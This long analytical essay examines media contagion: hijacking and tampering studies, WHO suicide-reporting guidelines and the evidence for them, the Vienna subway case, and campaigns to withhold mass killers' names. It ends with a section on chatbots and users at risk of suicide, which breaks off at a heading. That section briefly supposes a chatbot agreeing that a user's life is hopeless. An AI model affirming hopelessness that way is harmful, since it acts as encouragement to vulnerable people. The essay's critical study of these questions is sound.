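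Dugan and colleagues tested for contagion in 826 hijackings worldwide between 1947 and 1985. They measured recent success as the share of the last three attempts that had succeeded, divided by the time those attempts spanned. When this measure was high, the next attempt came sooner. The estimate for flights from the United States was about the same size but not statistically significant. They write that attempts in general were not followed by more attempts, so only successful ones seem to be contagious.

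Their table seems to contradict this. As printed, it shows a lower rate of new attempts after a longer gap between the last two, which means that attempts of every kind were bunched together. Either the sign in the table is wrong or the text describes it incorrectly. The measure of success also depends on how close together the attempts were, so some of the apparent effect of success may come from the same bunching. The model adjusts for new security policies and for a steady trend over the years, but hijackings rose sharply in 1968 and fell sharply after 1972. Holden's study is better evidence that success matters.

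His result may not carry over to mass killing. Both studies count a hijacking as successful if the hijackers reached their destination and the authorities didn't immediately kill or arrest them. Dugan and colleagues point out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 would be failures by this definition. Someone who wants fame or attention for a cause may see an earlier attack as a success even though the attacker died in it.

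An extortion scheme can inspire copies even when it fails. *The Power of Social Modeling*, a profile of Bandura, describes a television drama in which an extortionist threatens an airline with an unusual kind of bomb and the pilot outwits him. After the broadcast, extortion attempts using the same threat increased eightfold, and they rose again when stations repeated the programme. The profile gives no counts, and an eightfold rise in such a rare crime could be a handful of cases. But the threat was so unusual that the extortionists probably took it from the drama, despite seeing it fail there.

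Qantas paid one of these extortionists $560,000, so later imitators may have had a real success to copy. Bandura says the crimes would not have occurred without the programme. This particular threat probably wouldn't have been made, but the same people might have tried another kind of extortion. If we extend Bostrom's category of idea hazards to fiction, the drama was mainly an idea hazard, because it spread a scheme and not admiration for its extortionist, who lost.

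### Tampering with products

In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after someone poisoned a painkiller on sale in shops. Over the next month the US Food and Drug Administration received about 270 reports of suspected tampering with food and medicines. It thought only about 36 were genuine. Most of the apparent wave came from frightened customers who had started checking for tampering.

A crime's resemblance to a publicised one can also mislead people. *When severe violence becomes a script* recounts a Texas murder trial in which an expert witness testified that a television drama had shown a similar killing shortly before the crime. The prosecution suggested that the defendant had copied it. No such episode existed, and an appeals court reversed the conviction in 2005.

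Some of the tampering in 1982 was still probably copying, and the case is useful because police never identified the killer. Imitators had no person to identify with and no sign of what the killer had gained, although they could see the alarm he had caused. The case was therefore mainly an idea hazard, because it revealed a kind of crime that few people had thought of. Repeated coverage then added an attention hazard. Bostrom's template hazard is a poor fit unless we stretch "template" to include any act.

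### The al-Qaeda memo

In a 1999 memo, an al-Qaeda leader wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. An American journalist later found the memo on a computer in Kabul.

Taken at face value, this is an attention hazard of the kind Bostrom describes. The claim that the weapons were easy to make adds an idea hazard, whether or not the claim was true. It isn't a data hazard, because the warnings didn't have to include a recipe to alert the group. It isn't a template hazard either, because the warnings described something that might happen rather than someone who had done it.

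The memo may not be entirely reliable. A sect had released a chemical weapon on the Tokyo underground in 1995, which made news around the world, so Western warnings are unlikely to have been al-Qaeda's only source. The writer was also arguing for a weapons programme, and could use the enemy's fear as a reason to have the weapons.

Al-Qaeda isn't known to have carried out a biological attack. The warnings may have led it to consider and even choose these weapons, but its chance of succeeding seems to have stayed close to zero. Drawing as much attention to an act that takes no special skill would be much more dangerous.

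### Does an example always carry some know-how?

One objection to separating examples from instructions is that every example shows at least that the act is possible. Bostrom counts this as useful information, and writes that demonstrating that someone can build a nuclear bomb can make it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one. He discusses this under idea hazards, not template hazards.

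Every example conveys some information, as the objection says, but how much depends on what the audience already knows. Every other government learned from the first nuclear explosion that such a project could succeed. Readers also learned something new from the first reports of a new suicide method. Hardly anyone learns that suicide is possible from a celebrity's death by a familiar method, yet suicides rise afterwards.

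Hijackings fall somewhere in between. By 1970 it was well known that planes could be hijacked, but each success showed that a hijacker could still get away with it. Someone who acted on that news had raised his estimate of the odds of success and need not have admired the earlier hijacker. Some of the imitation in Holden's data may therefore have come from an idea hazard, even though it looks like the result of a template hazard.

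Researchers could separate emulation from the effect of news about the odds by looking at who copied whom. Emulation should be stronger when the imitator resembled or looked up to the hijacker, while news about the odds should have the same effect whoever the hijacker was. Until someone does this, celebrity suicides are better evidence for a template hazard than hijackings, even though their estimated effect is far smaller.

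## Guidelines for reporting suicide and whether they work

An editor can rarely ignore a famous person's suicide, so advice to journalists is mostly about how to report it. The World Health Organization (WHO) first published such advice in 2000. The fourth and current edition, WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023), makes 14 recommendations, six on what to do and eight on what to avoid. (Anyone who needs to talk can reach Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, or call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, day or night.)

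Under the guidelines, newspapers should put the story on an inside page, and broadcasters should not lead with it. An editor who decides to mention the method should do so once, in general terms, in the middle of the story. Headlines should not include the word "suicide" unless the article is about prevention. Websites should switch off comments or monitor them. Every story should list services that offer help, but only a few, because a long list can overwhelm readers.

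### Which features of a story matter

Most research on imitation compares periods with and without publicity, so it can't show which part of a story did the harm. WHO cites an American study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues that looked at individual features of newspaper stories. When a young person's suicide was the first in a cluster, stories about it were often more prominent, explicit and detailed than stories about other suicides. They might run on the front page, put the method in the headline or mention a note. But a death that shocks a town may attract more coverage and also lead to further deaths for reasons other than the coverage.

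In a larger study of Toronto, published in 2018, the psychiatrist Mark Sinyor and his colleagues coded 6,367 articles from 2011 to 2014 and compared the city's suicides in the week after each article with a control period. The odds of a rise in suicides were about a third higher if the headline gave the method. The odds ratio was 1.36 (1.04 to 1.77) in one version of the estimate and 1.31 (0.99 to 1.72) in another. The word "suicide" in a headline made no detectable difference, although WHO advises against it. According to *Is the narrative the message?*, which reused the data, the Toronto study also found more deaths after articles that described a suicide as inevitable.

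These associations are fragile. The Toronto study covered 947 suicides, or four to five a week, and a weekly count that small typically varies by about two through chance alone. About 30 articles a week were compared with the same suicide count, which makes their effects hard to separate. The researchers also tested many features, so a few would probably look harmful by chance.

The table shows how well the evidence supports each of WHO's recommendations. "Judgement" means the advice rests on ethics, or on an argument about how readers will react, rather than on trials or counts of deaths.

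| WHO's advice | Main support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prominent or repeated stories | Larger rises after front-page and repeated coverage | Data |
| Avoid describing the method | Larger rise in deaths by the reported method; spread of new methods | Data, the strongest of any rule |
| Avoid naming the place | Deaths at places that reports had made well known | Some data |
| Avoid sensational, romantic or normalising language | Rises after reports that repeated misconceptions; little on wording itself | Mostly judgement |
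| Avoid giving a single cause | Readers with the same trouble may identify with the person | Judgement |
| Avoid sensational headlines | Supported by the cluster study; mixed results in Toronto | Mixed data |
| Avoid photographs, recordings and links | More pictures in coverage that preceded clusters | Some data |
| Avoid details of a suicide note | More mentions of notes in coverage that preceded clusters | Mostly judgement |
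| Say where to find help | Calls and deaths after the rapper Logic's song | Some data |
| Give accurate facts about suicide | Readers tend to remember myths even when an article corrects them | Mostly judgement |
| Report stories of coping | Randomised trials on suicidal thoughts | Data, but weak on deaths |
| Take extra care with celebrities | Rise in suicides after celebrity deaths | Data on the danger, not on the remedy |
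| Take care when interviewing bereaved people | Protection of the person interviewed | Judgement |
| Recognise that the work can affect journalists | Concern for their welfare | Judgement |

WHO overstates the evidence on celebrity suicides. It says suicides rise by 13% after "sensationalist" reporting, but the meta-analysis behind that figure did not separate sensational coverage from careful coverage. WHO also describes the reporting of Robin Williams's death as sensationalist, citing a study that did not analyse the coverage systematically. Both studies are a good reason for careful reporting, but they don't show how many deaths it would have prevented.

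The evidence for giving a helpline number is encouraging but hard to interpret. According to WHO, during the 34 days when Logic's song drew the most attention, the American crisis line received over 9,000 more calls than expected and there were 245 fewer suicides. That is one fewer death for every 37 extra calls, which seems too large a fall for the calls alone to explain. If the fall was real, the song probably also helped people who never called.

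### The Vienna subway

The best-known test of reporting guidelines took place in Vienna, where the first parts of the subway opened in 1978. Subway suicides rose sharply from 1984, and newspapers reported them dramatically. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and presented them to the press.

Cox, Owens and colleagues (2013), in *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, give the counts on either side of that date. In the first half of 1987, nine people died by suicide on the subway and ten attempted it. In the second half, two people died and one attempted it. Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess (1994), in *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway*, report that suicides fell by 75% and stayed down for five years. (The figure of 84% that some accounts give combines deaths and attempts, which fell from 19 to three.)

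Sonneck and colleagues say that the discussions led newspapers to agree not to report cases of suicide, and in 1988 the press reported no subway suicides. Thomas and colleagues describe the guidelines as banning newspapers from reporting suicide methods, but the newspapers agreed to the change, and it covered whole cases, not only methods. Vienna is therefore mostly a test of not reporting suicides, whereas WHO now recommends reporting them carefully.

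The counts are small. If each of the 11 deaths in 1987 had been equally likely to fall in either half of the year, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would occur about 7% of the time. For deaths and attempts together, a split at least as uneven as 19 to three would occur less than 0.1% of the time. But both calculations assume that the events were independent. If people were imitating one another, suicides would cluster, and chance could produce larger swings.

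Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high count to be followed by a more ordinary one. The association acted when suicides were alarmingly frequent, so the count before the guidelines was likely to be unusually high. In *Predictors of suicide and suicide attempt in subway stations*, Niederkrotenthaler, Sonneck and colleagues count 185 suicides on the subway from 1979 to 2009, an average of three every six months. The first half of 1987 had three times that many, and the second half was close to normal.

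Regression to the mean is a less convincing explanation here than it would be for a fall after one bad half-year, because the numbers had been rising for about three years and then stayed low for five. *The socio-environmental determinants of railway suicide* describes a study that found that, during the period of heavy reporting, there were more subway suicides when more stations were open. A growing network could help explain the rise, but the number of stations can't explain the fall unless some closed.

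An outbreak can also end without any change in the news, and Vienna had no comparison city to show whether this one would have ended anyway. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, a review, notes that the Vienna researchers found no significant association between clusters of suicides and media reports. Such a link might be expected if individual stories were triggering suicides, but it would be hard to detect with so few deaths. Cox and colleagues call the study well designed, but they consider the evidence for media guidance weaker than the evidence for physical barriers, which nine studies support. The press agreement probably helped, given the timing and persistence of the fall, but the true effect could be much smaller than 75%.

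### From one city to national figures

Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck (2007) tested whether the guidelines had reduced suicides across Austria by modelling annual suicides from 1946 to 2005. They estimated that there were 81 fewer suicides a year (13 to 149) after the guidelines than the earlier pattern predicted. They also divided the country into three areas by readership of the cooperating newspapers. Most of the reduction occurred in the area with the highest readership.

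This comparison is the strongest part of the study, because a national cause such as better treatment for depression should have reduced suicides in all three areas. However, areas with different newspapers may differ in other ways. Austria's suicide rate began a long decline in 1987 and fell by about 35% over 18 years. Austria had roughly 2,000 suicides a year when the guidelines appeared, so 81 is about 4% of the total. Most of the decline must therefore have had other causes.

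The subway can account for only a small part of the 81. A fall from nine deaths per half-year to two is 14 fewer a year, so the other 67 would have to come from quieter coverage of other suicides. Yet Sonneck, in *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)*, had concluded that any influence of media reports was substantial only for particular methods.

An effect of 81 deaths a year is also large compared with the known effect of celebrity suicides. If one celebrity's death a year raised suicides by 10% for a month, it would cause about 17 extra deaths in a country with 2,000 suicides a year. Preventing all of them would reduce the annual total by less than 1%, and that total varies by about 45 through chance alone. To save 81 lives a year, guidelines would have to make ordinary coverage safer as well. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism*, which analysed 14,638 Austrian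 articles spanning a century, linked a high volume of harmful reporting to higher suicide rates, but many other things also changed during that time.

*Changes in suicide reporting quality and deaths in Ontario*, by Sinyor, Kiss and colleagues, compared articles from before and after Canada's 2009 national guidelines. Reporting improved on ten harmful features, but the number of suicides in Ontario did not change. This result is less encouraging than Vienna's, although a 1% benefit would have been just as hard to detect in Ontario as in Austria.

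A second Canadian effort included forums and talks for journalists. According to *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement*, the share of articles about a specific person's death or suicidality then fell from 78% to 34%. Some of this drop may reflect a change in what was happening in the news, since the share of articles about assisted death fell from 20% to 2%.

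South Korea issued its first guidelines in 2004. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) found two evaluations of them. One compared printed newspapers in the eight months before and after the guidelines, and the other compared online news from the first half of 2004 with the first half of 2013. Both measured the quality of reporting, not deaths. In the second, a change over nine years could have many causes besides the guidelines. Suicides rose sharply after a Korean celebrity's death in 2008, so publishing guidelines was clearly not enough to prevent such a rise. But the rise doesn't show what would have happened if every newspaper had followed them.

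Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, articles were 33% more likely to leave out the method (interval 15% to 53%), 56% more likely to give accurate facts about suicide and 16% more likely to avoid blaming a single cause. Journalists were no better at avoiding prominent placement, photographs or details of suicide notes. Articles also appeared much more likely to give sources of help, but the interval for that estimate ran from a slight decline to a thirteenfold increase.

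Only three of the studies measured deaths, one in Austria and two in Canada. Their pooled rate ratio was 0.97 (0.84 to 1.11), which is consistent with anything from a 16% fall in suicides to an 11% rise. The ratio also compares whole periods before and after the guidelines, 17 and 18 years long in Austria, so it includes the effect of everything else that changed. The paper's conclusion that guidelines are unlikely to cause harm is reasonable, but the data on deaths are too imprecise to establish it.

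### How often journalists follow the advice

Compliance with the guidelines varies widely. *Suicide in the press* found that 82% of a set of Italian newspaper articles gave the method, 54% described it in detail and 71% used the word "suicide" in the title. *Media-based surveillance of suicide in Türkiye* says that Turkish reports often describe methods explicitly and give little information about help. *Quality of Media Reporting of Suicide in Nepal* found that 17% of 165 articles in the country's English-language newspapers ran on the front page and 69% named the person who had died.

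*Investigating the impact of parallel media engagement initiatives on suicide reporting* compared 150 articles from Canadian newspapers with 150 from Israeli ones. The suicide method appeared in 25% of the Canadian articles and 65% of the Israeli ones, and simplistic reasons for the death appeared in 28% and 63%. One Canadian article glorified suicide, compared with 50 Israeli articles. The paper gives the Israeli share as 33%, but coders checked only 120 of the Israeli articles for glorification, so the correct figure is 42%. The Canadian newspapers were broadsheets and the Israeli ones tabloids, so the type of newspaper may explain as much of the difference as the country does.

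Reporting guidelines are hardest to follow after a celebrity's suicide, when they matter most and competition for readers is strongest. India's Press Council issued guidelines in 2019, but a 2021 study cited by WHO found a large increase in internet searches for suicide methods after later sensational coverage of a celebrity's suicide there. This doesn't show that suicide attempts increased, and some people would have been searching for news of the death. Australia's newspapers improved their coverage of celebrity suicides, according to Scotti Requena and colleagues, who suggest this may be because journalists there helped write the guidelines and received regular briefings and support.

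Guidelines are harder to apply to social media, since most people who post about a death have no editor. WHO discourages sharing stories of suicide online or linking to suicidal material, and suggests that platforms run help centres and decide in advance how to respond to users at risk. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and other large companies contributed to the recommendations for platforms that WHO cites. An Australian project called #chatsafe advises young people on how to talk about suicide safely. The American Association of Suicidology's page *Media Reporting* refers journalists to the 2023 edition of WHO's guidance, including its advice on digital media. It is unclear whether such advice works on platforms. Scotti Requena and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2025, and every evaluation of reporting quality they included examined news articles rather than users' posts.

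### Journalists' objections

Some Canadian journalists opposed the guidelines, and Scotti Requena and colleagues think this may have weakened the guidelines' effect. One objection is that the evidence doesn't justify telling reporters what to write. An early review, *Media Guidelines on the Reporting of Suicide*, found too little evidence to show whether guidelines changed journalism or suicide rates. The evidence that they change journalism has since improved, but the evidence on deaths is still poor. The field is also small. Niederkrotenthaler co-led the current WHO edition and worked on the Austrian evaluation, the celebrity meta-analysis and the 2026 review.

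An editor doesn't need proof from national statistics to leave out the method of a suicide. The detail is rarely essential to the story, and the research on new suicide methods gives a strong reason to omit it. This argument is weaker for rules that rest on judgement, such as keeping the word "suicide" out of headlines, which can make an article harder to understand or find.

Press freedom is a more serious objection. WHO urges caution about naming places, including prisons and psychiatric hospitals, which the public has good reason to scrutinise. Publicity about a place can even save lives. Cox and colleagues describe a site in Switzerland where a safety barrier was built after heavy media attention and there were no suicides in the next four years. Supporters can answer that most guidelines are voluntary. They can also say that a reporter can expose a dangerous site or a negligent prison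 without explaining how anyone died, but the reporter usually still has to name the institution.

The guidelines are also hard to apply to assisted dying. WHO tells journalists not to present suicide as a viable solution, but a newspaper covering a proposed law has to report the views of people who think it can be one. *Media portrayals of assisted suicide before, during, and after legalization changes* found that Austrian newspapers often romanticised assisted suicide and often stigmatised it, and recommended adapting the guidelines for this subject.

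A third objection is that silence makes suicide seem shameful and leaves people afraid to ask for help. WHO agrees that silence is harmful. It says that talking openly about suicide does not lead people to take their lives, and it encourages stories about recovery and prevention. But it also warns that flooding a community with coverage can do harm even when the stories are educational. The Vienna agreement can't show how much coverage is best, because it replaced dramatic stories with almost no coverage.

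## Withholding the names of mass killers

The best-known rule for reporting a mass killing is to leave out the killer's name and face, which is called notoriety denial. It differs from the best-supported rule for reporting a suicide, which is to leave out the method.

Tom and Caren Teves did much to start the push to withhold mass killers' names. In July 2012 a gunman killed their son Alex and 11 other people at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado. The couple were travelling out of state, and it took them 15 hours to learn that Alex had died. During those hours they heard repeatedly about the gunman and almost nothing about the victims, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Should mass shooters remain nameless?* They then founded a campaign called No Notoriety.

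### What the campaigns ask for

The Teves family's campaign, No Notoriety, accepts some naming of killers, despite its reputation for asking for complete silence. Its *Q & A with Our Founders* allows one mention of the name per story but rules out names in headlines and photographs on the top half of a front page. The limits don't apply while a suspect is on the run.

A second campaign, Don't Name Them, comes from the ALERRT Center at Texas State University, which trains police to respond to shootings. The center wants the media to focus on the victims, the survivors and the people who intervened rather than the attackers. The center's director told the television station KJRH that some people won't attack if they can't expect the attention they want.

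*Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, but Report Everything Else*, by the criminologists Lankford and Madfis (2018), credits both campaigns but suggests they may have tried to limit too much. Friends and relatives often prevent attacks by reporting warning signs, which they learn partly from coverage of earlier attackers' lives. Lankford and Madfis would therefore ban the attacker's name and face but let journalists report everything else "in as much detail as desired".

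| Proposal | Name | Picture | Other facts about the killer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Notoriety | Once per story, never in a headline | Not on the top half of the front page | Yes, but no manifestos and no flattering description |
| Don't Name Them | No | Less attention to the attacker in general | Less attention to the attacker in general |
| Lankford and Madfis | Never, including past killers | Never, unless the face is hidden | Anything |

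Lankford also organised an open letter with the same rules as his proposal. It is dated 2 October 2017, the day after a gunman killed 58 people in Las Vegas. Live Science's *Experts Call for Mass Killers' Names to Be Kept Quiet* reported 147 signatories, and a later paper reported 149. The signatories included Langman, Meindl, Meloy and Dugan, whose research on role models, imitation, threat assessment and hijacking appears in earlier sections.

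According to the text reprinted by Gun Culture 2.0 (2017), a blog whose author signed the letter, some signatories thought the change would deter people who want fame, some that it would reduce copying, and some that it would stop killers competing over the number of victims. The letter is good evidence that many experts support the policy, but not that they agree on how it would work.

The most prominent refusal to name a killer came from New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern. Four days after the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, she told Parliament that the attacker had wanted notoriety and that she would never say his name. She asked others to speak the names of the dead instead (Ardern, 2019, *Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern's House Statement on Christchurch mosques terror attack*).

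### Do mass killers want fame, and do they get it?

The case for withholding names has five premises: some killers want fame, news coverage supplies it, the name and face are the part of the coverage that matters, some people wouldn't attack if they knew nobody would name them, and the public would lose little by not knowing who the killers were. The evidence is strongest for the first two.

Lankford (2016), in *Fame-Seeking Rampage Shooters*, looked for attackers who had said or written that they wanted to be famous, searching every suicide note, manifesto and video he could find, along with earlier research and news reports. Leaving a manifesto wasn't enough to count as a fame-seeker. He found 24 fame-seekers between 1966 and 2015, 18 of them in the United States, and compared those 18 with 201 other American attackers. The fame-seekers were younger (20 on average, against 35) and killed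 more people (7.2 on average, against 3.0). They made up about 8% of the American attackers and caused about 18% of the deaths.

The 8% figure is probably too low, because many attackers never reveal a motive. But Lankford did not always apply as high a standard of proof as he describes. One attacker he quotes begins by denying that the attack was a bid for attention.

The difference in deaths may come partly from how he found his cases. Police and reporters look much harder into the motives of a man who kills 30 people than those of one who kills two, so a wish for fame is more likely to come to light after a deadly attack. The average also depends heavily on a few cases. Without the 32 deaths at Virginia Tech, it would fall from 7.2 to about 5.8.

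Lankford and Silver (2020), in *Why Have Public Mass Shootings Become More Deadly?*, argue that the desire for fame has helped make attacks deadlier. They examined 165 American public mass shootings from 1966 to August 2019. The average number of deaths rose from 6.2 before 2010 to 9.1 afterwards, while the median stayed at five, so the change was concentrated in the deadliest attacks. A small group of attackers trying to outdo one another would produce this pattern, but so would easier access to semi-automatic rifles, which the paper also discusses, if only some attackers used them.

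Jetter and Walker's finding that attackers didn't avoid major sporting events is some evidence against fame as a main motive, but it is weak.

News coverage gives killers attention. Pacific Standard's *Does Naming the Shooter in the Media Lead to More Mass Violence?* describes a study of 4,934 newspaper photographs published after three mass shootings. Per person, the papers pictured the attackers 16 times as often as the victims. The gap in total photographs was smaller because there were many more victims than attackers. After the 2015 shooting at Umpqua Community College in Oregon, for example, newspapers ran 101 photographs of the attacker and 59 of the nine people he killed.

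In an interview with The Journalist's Resource, Lankford said that one of the two Boston Marathon bombers received publicity worth nearly $10 million in the month of the attack, more than almost any American celebrity. Dolan (2019) reports in *Study finds fame-seeking mass shooters tend to receive more media attention* that killers who want fame tend to get more coverage than other mass shooters. One likely reason is that they kill more people.

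### Is the name the part that matters?

The third premise has almost no direct evidence. Jetter and Walker's studies measured how much news there was about shootings, not how often it named the attacker. Even if their results are right, a story without a name might have the same effect.

Lankford and Madfis argue that copycats want to be like the killer as well as to do what he did. They compare copycats to teenagers who wanted to be like the basketball player Michael Jordan, not just to play like him. Langman's research on role models supports the claim that copycats want to be like the killer. But a reader can identify with a killer's age, grievances and humiliations without knowing his name.

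The criminologists' own example shows the difficulty. In 2016 a 17-year-old shot 11 people in La Loche, Saskatchewan, killing four. Canadian newspapers didn't name him because of his age. But one newspaper reconstructed the attack moment by moment, reported that other students had bullied him about his appearance, and printed a message he had sent during the shooting. A bullied teenager elsewhere could easily identify with him after reading that story.

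In Bostrom's terms, leaving out the name removes some of the reward but leaves most of the template. Lankford and Madfis's fourth rule also puts no limit on describing the killer's method, although research on suicide gives editors a stronger reason to omit it than any other detail. The Teves family's campaign is more lenient about the name, but its objection to manifestos and flattering descriptions does more to weaken the example.

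A location can also identify attackers without naming them. The phrase "the Columbine attackers" identifies two people as precisely as their names would, and one later attacker named his plan after the school.

### What newsrooms and police do now

Journalists name mass shooters less than they used to. Hrach (2022), in *News media heeding call to limit naming perpetrators in mass shootings*, counted how often news reports named the attacker in the week after American mass shootings from 1999 to 2021. Deadlier attacks led to more naming throughout that period. After adjusting for the number of deaths, he found that naming began to decline in 2012, the year of the Aurora attack. The study was unpublished when he described it, and he didn't check whether coverage of attackers' motives and backgrounds had declined too.

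Police contributed to the change. After a shooting at a grocery store in Collierville, Tennessee, in 2021, an officer held up a sheet of paper with the suspect's name on it instead of saying it aloud, which kept the name out of the broadcast audio but still gave it to the reporters in the room. WHYY's *Should media avoid naming the gunmen in mass shootings?* reports that in Aurora, Illinois, in 2019, a police chief said a gunman's name once for the media and promised never to say it again. When a suspect is still at large, as after the Brooklyn subway shooting of April 2022, police publish the name to help find him.

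The Associated Press, which supplies stories to thousands of outlets, takes a middle position. It names suspects the police have identified, but if the crime was meant to attract publicity, it tries to use the name only as often as readers need it.

The coverage of Christchurch shows that news outlets can exercise considerable restraint and still leave gaps. *What we learned from analyzing thousands of stories on the Christchurch shooting*, in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, analysed 6,337 stories from 508 news sources in five countries. It found that only 14% of American publications named the attacker, compared with 30% of British ones. This test was stricter than the Teves family's rule, because a single mention counted as a breach.

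Readers were much more likely to see the name than these figures suggest. Fewer than 20% of all the stories included it, but 47% of those shared more than 50,000 times on Facebook did (the same article elsewhere gives 45%). The name may not be why people shared them, since large outlets such as the BBC get more shares whatever they publish. The most popular story of the week was a set of biographies of the victims, which people shared almost 1.4 million times.

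Despite this restraint, the Christchurch attacker became a model for later far-right attackers who cited him. Fuller coverage might have inspired more people, but the case shows that a killer can find followers even when most of the press withholds his name.

News outlets' practice remained uneven after that. In *Mass shootings in the United States*, Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, counted 179 mentions of the Buffalo and Uvalde attackers' names on US cable news channels in 2022, with 108 on Fox News, 47 on CNN and 24 on MSNBC. After a shooting at a Georgia high school in September 2024, a columnist for the education magazine Kappan complained that *The Washington Post* kept naming the suspect, a juvenile, in every brief update.

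### Has withholding names prevented any attacks?

Nobody appears to have tested whether withholding killers' names reduces attacks. Lankford and Madfis cite no study showing that it does, and they say it may be impossible to predict how many attacks it would prevent. They argue by analogy, saying that many writers, musicians and inventors would give up if they knew nobody would ever learn their names. Hrach says his research can't determine whether the decline in naming made mass shootings more or less likely.

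The precedents that supporters cite don't show that withholding killers' names prevents attacks. American broadcasters don't show fans who run onto the field at baseball and football games, partly to discourage others, but Lankford and Madfis give no evidence that fewer fans now do it. The Vienna newspapers that stopped reporting subway suicides left out whole cases, not only names.

The deadliest attacks became more common in the 2010s, just as the naming of killers declined. This shows little about the effect of withholding names, because the decline was partial and much else changed at the same time.

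There are also too few attacks to measure a policy's effect reliably. If a new policy halved the American rate of about five public mass shootings a year, researchers would need nine or ten years of data on each side of the change to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the policy prevented one attack in ten, they would need about 300 years on each side. A national policy would also leave no comparison group, because news outlets reach the whole country.

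Researchers would do better to measure something more common than attacks, such as serious plots and threats, or to measure an earlier step. One way to do this is to use Canada's practice of hiding the names of attackers under 18. If names matter, later attackers should cite an unnamed 17-year-old less often than a comparable 18-year-old whom the press named. Canada alone has too few cases, so the comparison would have to include other countries with similar rules. It would show whether names help to create role models, but not how many attacks follow.

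The policy could also have an unwanted effect. Lankford predicted that fame-seekers would try to kill more people and look for new ways to get attention. A killer whose name will be withheld might still try to make his attack famous, and rules that let journalists report everything else would not discourage him.

### The objections

Many journalists worry about accountability. Poynter (2019), a journalism institute, recalls that colleagues criticized the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper, an early supporter of withholding names, and the few who joined him, because they thought a near-total ban would prevent reporters from holding institutions to account. Publishing a killer's name can prompt people who knew him to come forward, and it lets outsiders check what the authorities say about him, though a reporter can investigate his gun purchases or his dealings with the police without printing it.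 One mention is enough for both purposes, so the objection is much stronger against a total ban than against the Teves family's rule.

Preventing rumours is another reason to publish the name once. If news outlets withhold it, people online may blame someone innocent. In an interview with CJR, Lankford and Madfis accepted that correctly identifying a suspect in breaking news can prevent this. This is a concession, because their written proposal allows the name only during a search for an escaped suspect. *By Not Naming Mass Shooters, Is the Media Making Us More Racist?*, an opinion piece from Smerconish, adds that withholding names could reinforce racial stereotypes. That is a guess about how readers respond, which an experiment could test.

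Researchers who study mass killers rely heavily on news reports, but they rarely need to print names. Lankford's 2016 paper listed all 24 fame-seekers by name. His 2020 paper with Silver named no attackers, and this didn't weaken its analysis. Researchers still need names to match records, but they can get the names from court files and police reports.

The hardest objection to answer is that names will circulate online anyway. No Notoriety replies that anyone can get onto the internet, but the front page of *The New York Times* is much harder to reach. Lankford and Madfis similarly argue that these attackers want everyone to know them and wouldn't be satisfied with attention from a few forums.

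Withholding names is a reasonable way to deny killers fame as a reward, but a weaker way to stop them from becoming role models. The man who attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 had spent more than two years on a forum that idolised mass killers. He complained there that the media had ignored one school shooter, whom he evidently knew about anyway. People like him, who are the most likely to copy an earlier attacker, are also the least likely to depend on newspapers for the name.

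Survivors have a reason to want restraint in coverage, whether or not it deters other shooters. Nieman Reports' *Journalists Can Do Better Covering Mass Shootings* describes a survey of more than 165 survivors from 48 American communities. Of those who had dealt with the media, 47% found the experience exploitative. The researchers advise journalists not to feature the killer alongside the people he harmed. One Columbine survivor was upset to find that television programmes had cut from her interviews to pictures of the murderers.

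## AI systems asked about suicide and violence

A newspaper gives every reader the same story, and anyone can look it up later. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, in private, and the exchange can continue for months. (Anyone having thoughts of suicide can reach a person at any hour, by calling or texting 988 in the United States and Canada or calling Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.)

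A chatbot can give someone an example, such as an admiring account of a famous suicide, or it can give instructions. Unlike a newspaper, it can also respond to the user's own plan. A reply agreeing that a person's life is hopeless works more like encouragement from a friend than like an example or instructions. It also falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, because it isn't true information. One conversation could therefore make someone more or less likely to consider an act, to choose it and to succeed in carrying it out.

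### Why death counts are unlikely to show an effect

Most research on contagion starts from a date, such as the day a suicide reached the front page. Chatbot use has no comparable date, because it spread gradually and people talk to chatbots every day about all kinds of subjects.

Suppose chatbots raised suicides in the United States by 1%. The country has about 49,000 suicides a year, according to Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, so the increase would be about nine deaths a week. The weekly total is about 940 and varies by about 30 through chance alone. No week would stand out, and over several years the extra deaths would look like part of the trend.

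A chatbot outage is the closest equivalent to a newspaper strike. Even if every chatbot failed on the same days, and researchers knew exactly how many deaths to expect, they would need nearly 600 such days to reliably detect a 1% change in deaths. Harm to some users and help to others could also cancel out in the total. A developer could learn more by randomly giving users one of two replies that clinicians consider safe, then comparing what those users write over the following weeks.

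### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025) puts that at roughly 1.2 million people. The headline is broader than the estimate, which doesn't count someone who asks about suicide for a school essay. OpenAI also found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. Both percentages are the company's own initial figures and are more than a year old.

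With so many users at risk, some will die soon after a conversation whatever the chatbot writes. On the crude American figures used earlier, people who have made a suicide plan die at a rate of about 1.6% a year. If the 1.2 million users had the same risk, about 370 would die in any given week even without any effect from ChatGPT. A death that follows a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the conversation caused it. But even a small effect would matter, because a relative change of 1% in that risk would mean about 190 more or fewer deaths a year.

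### What chatbots answer

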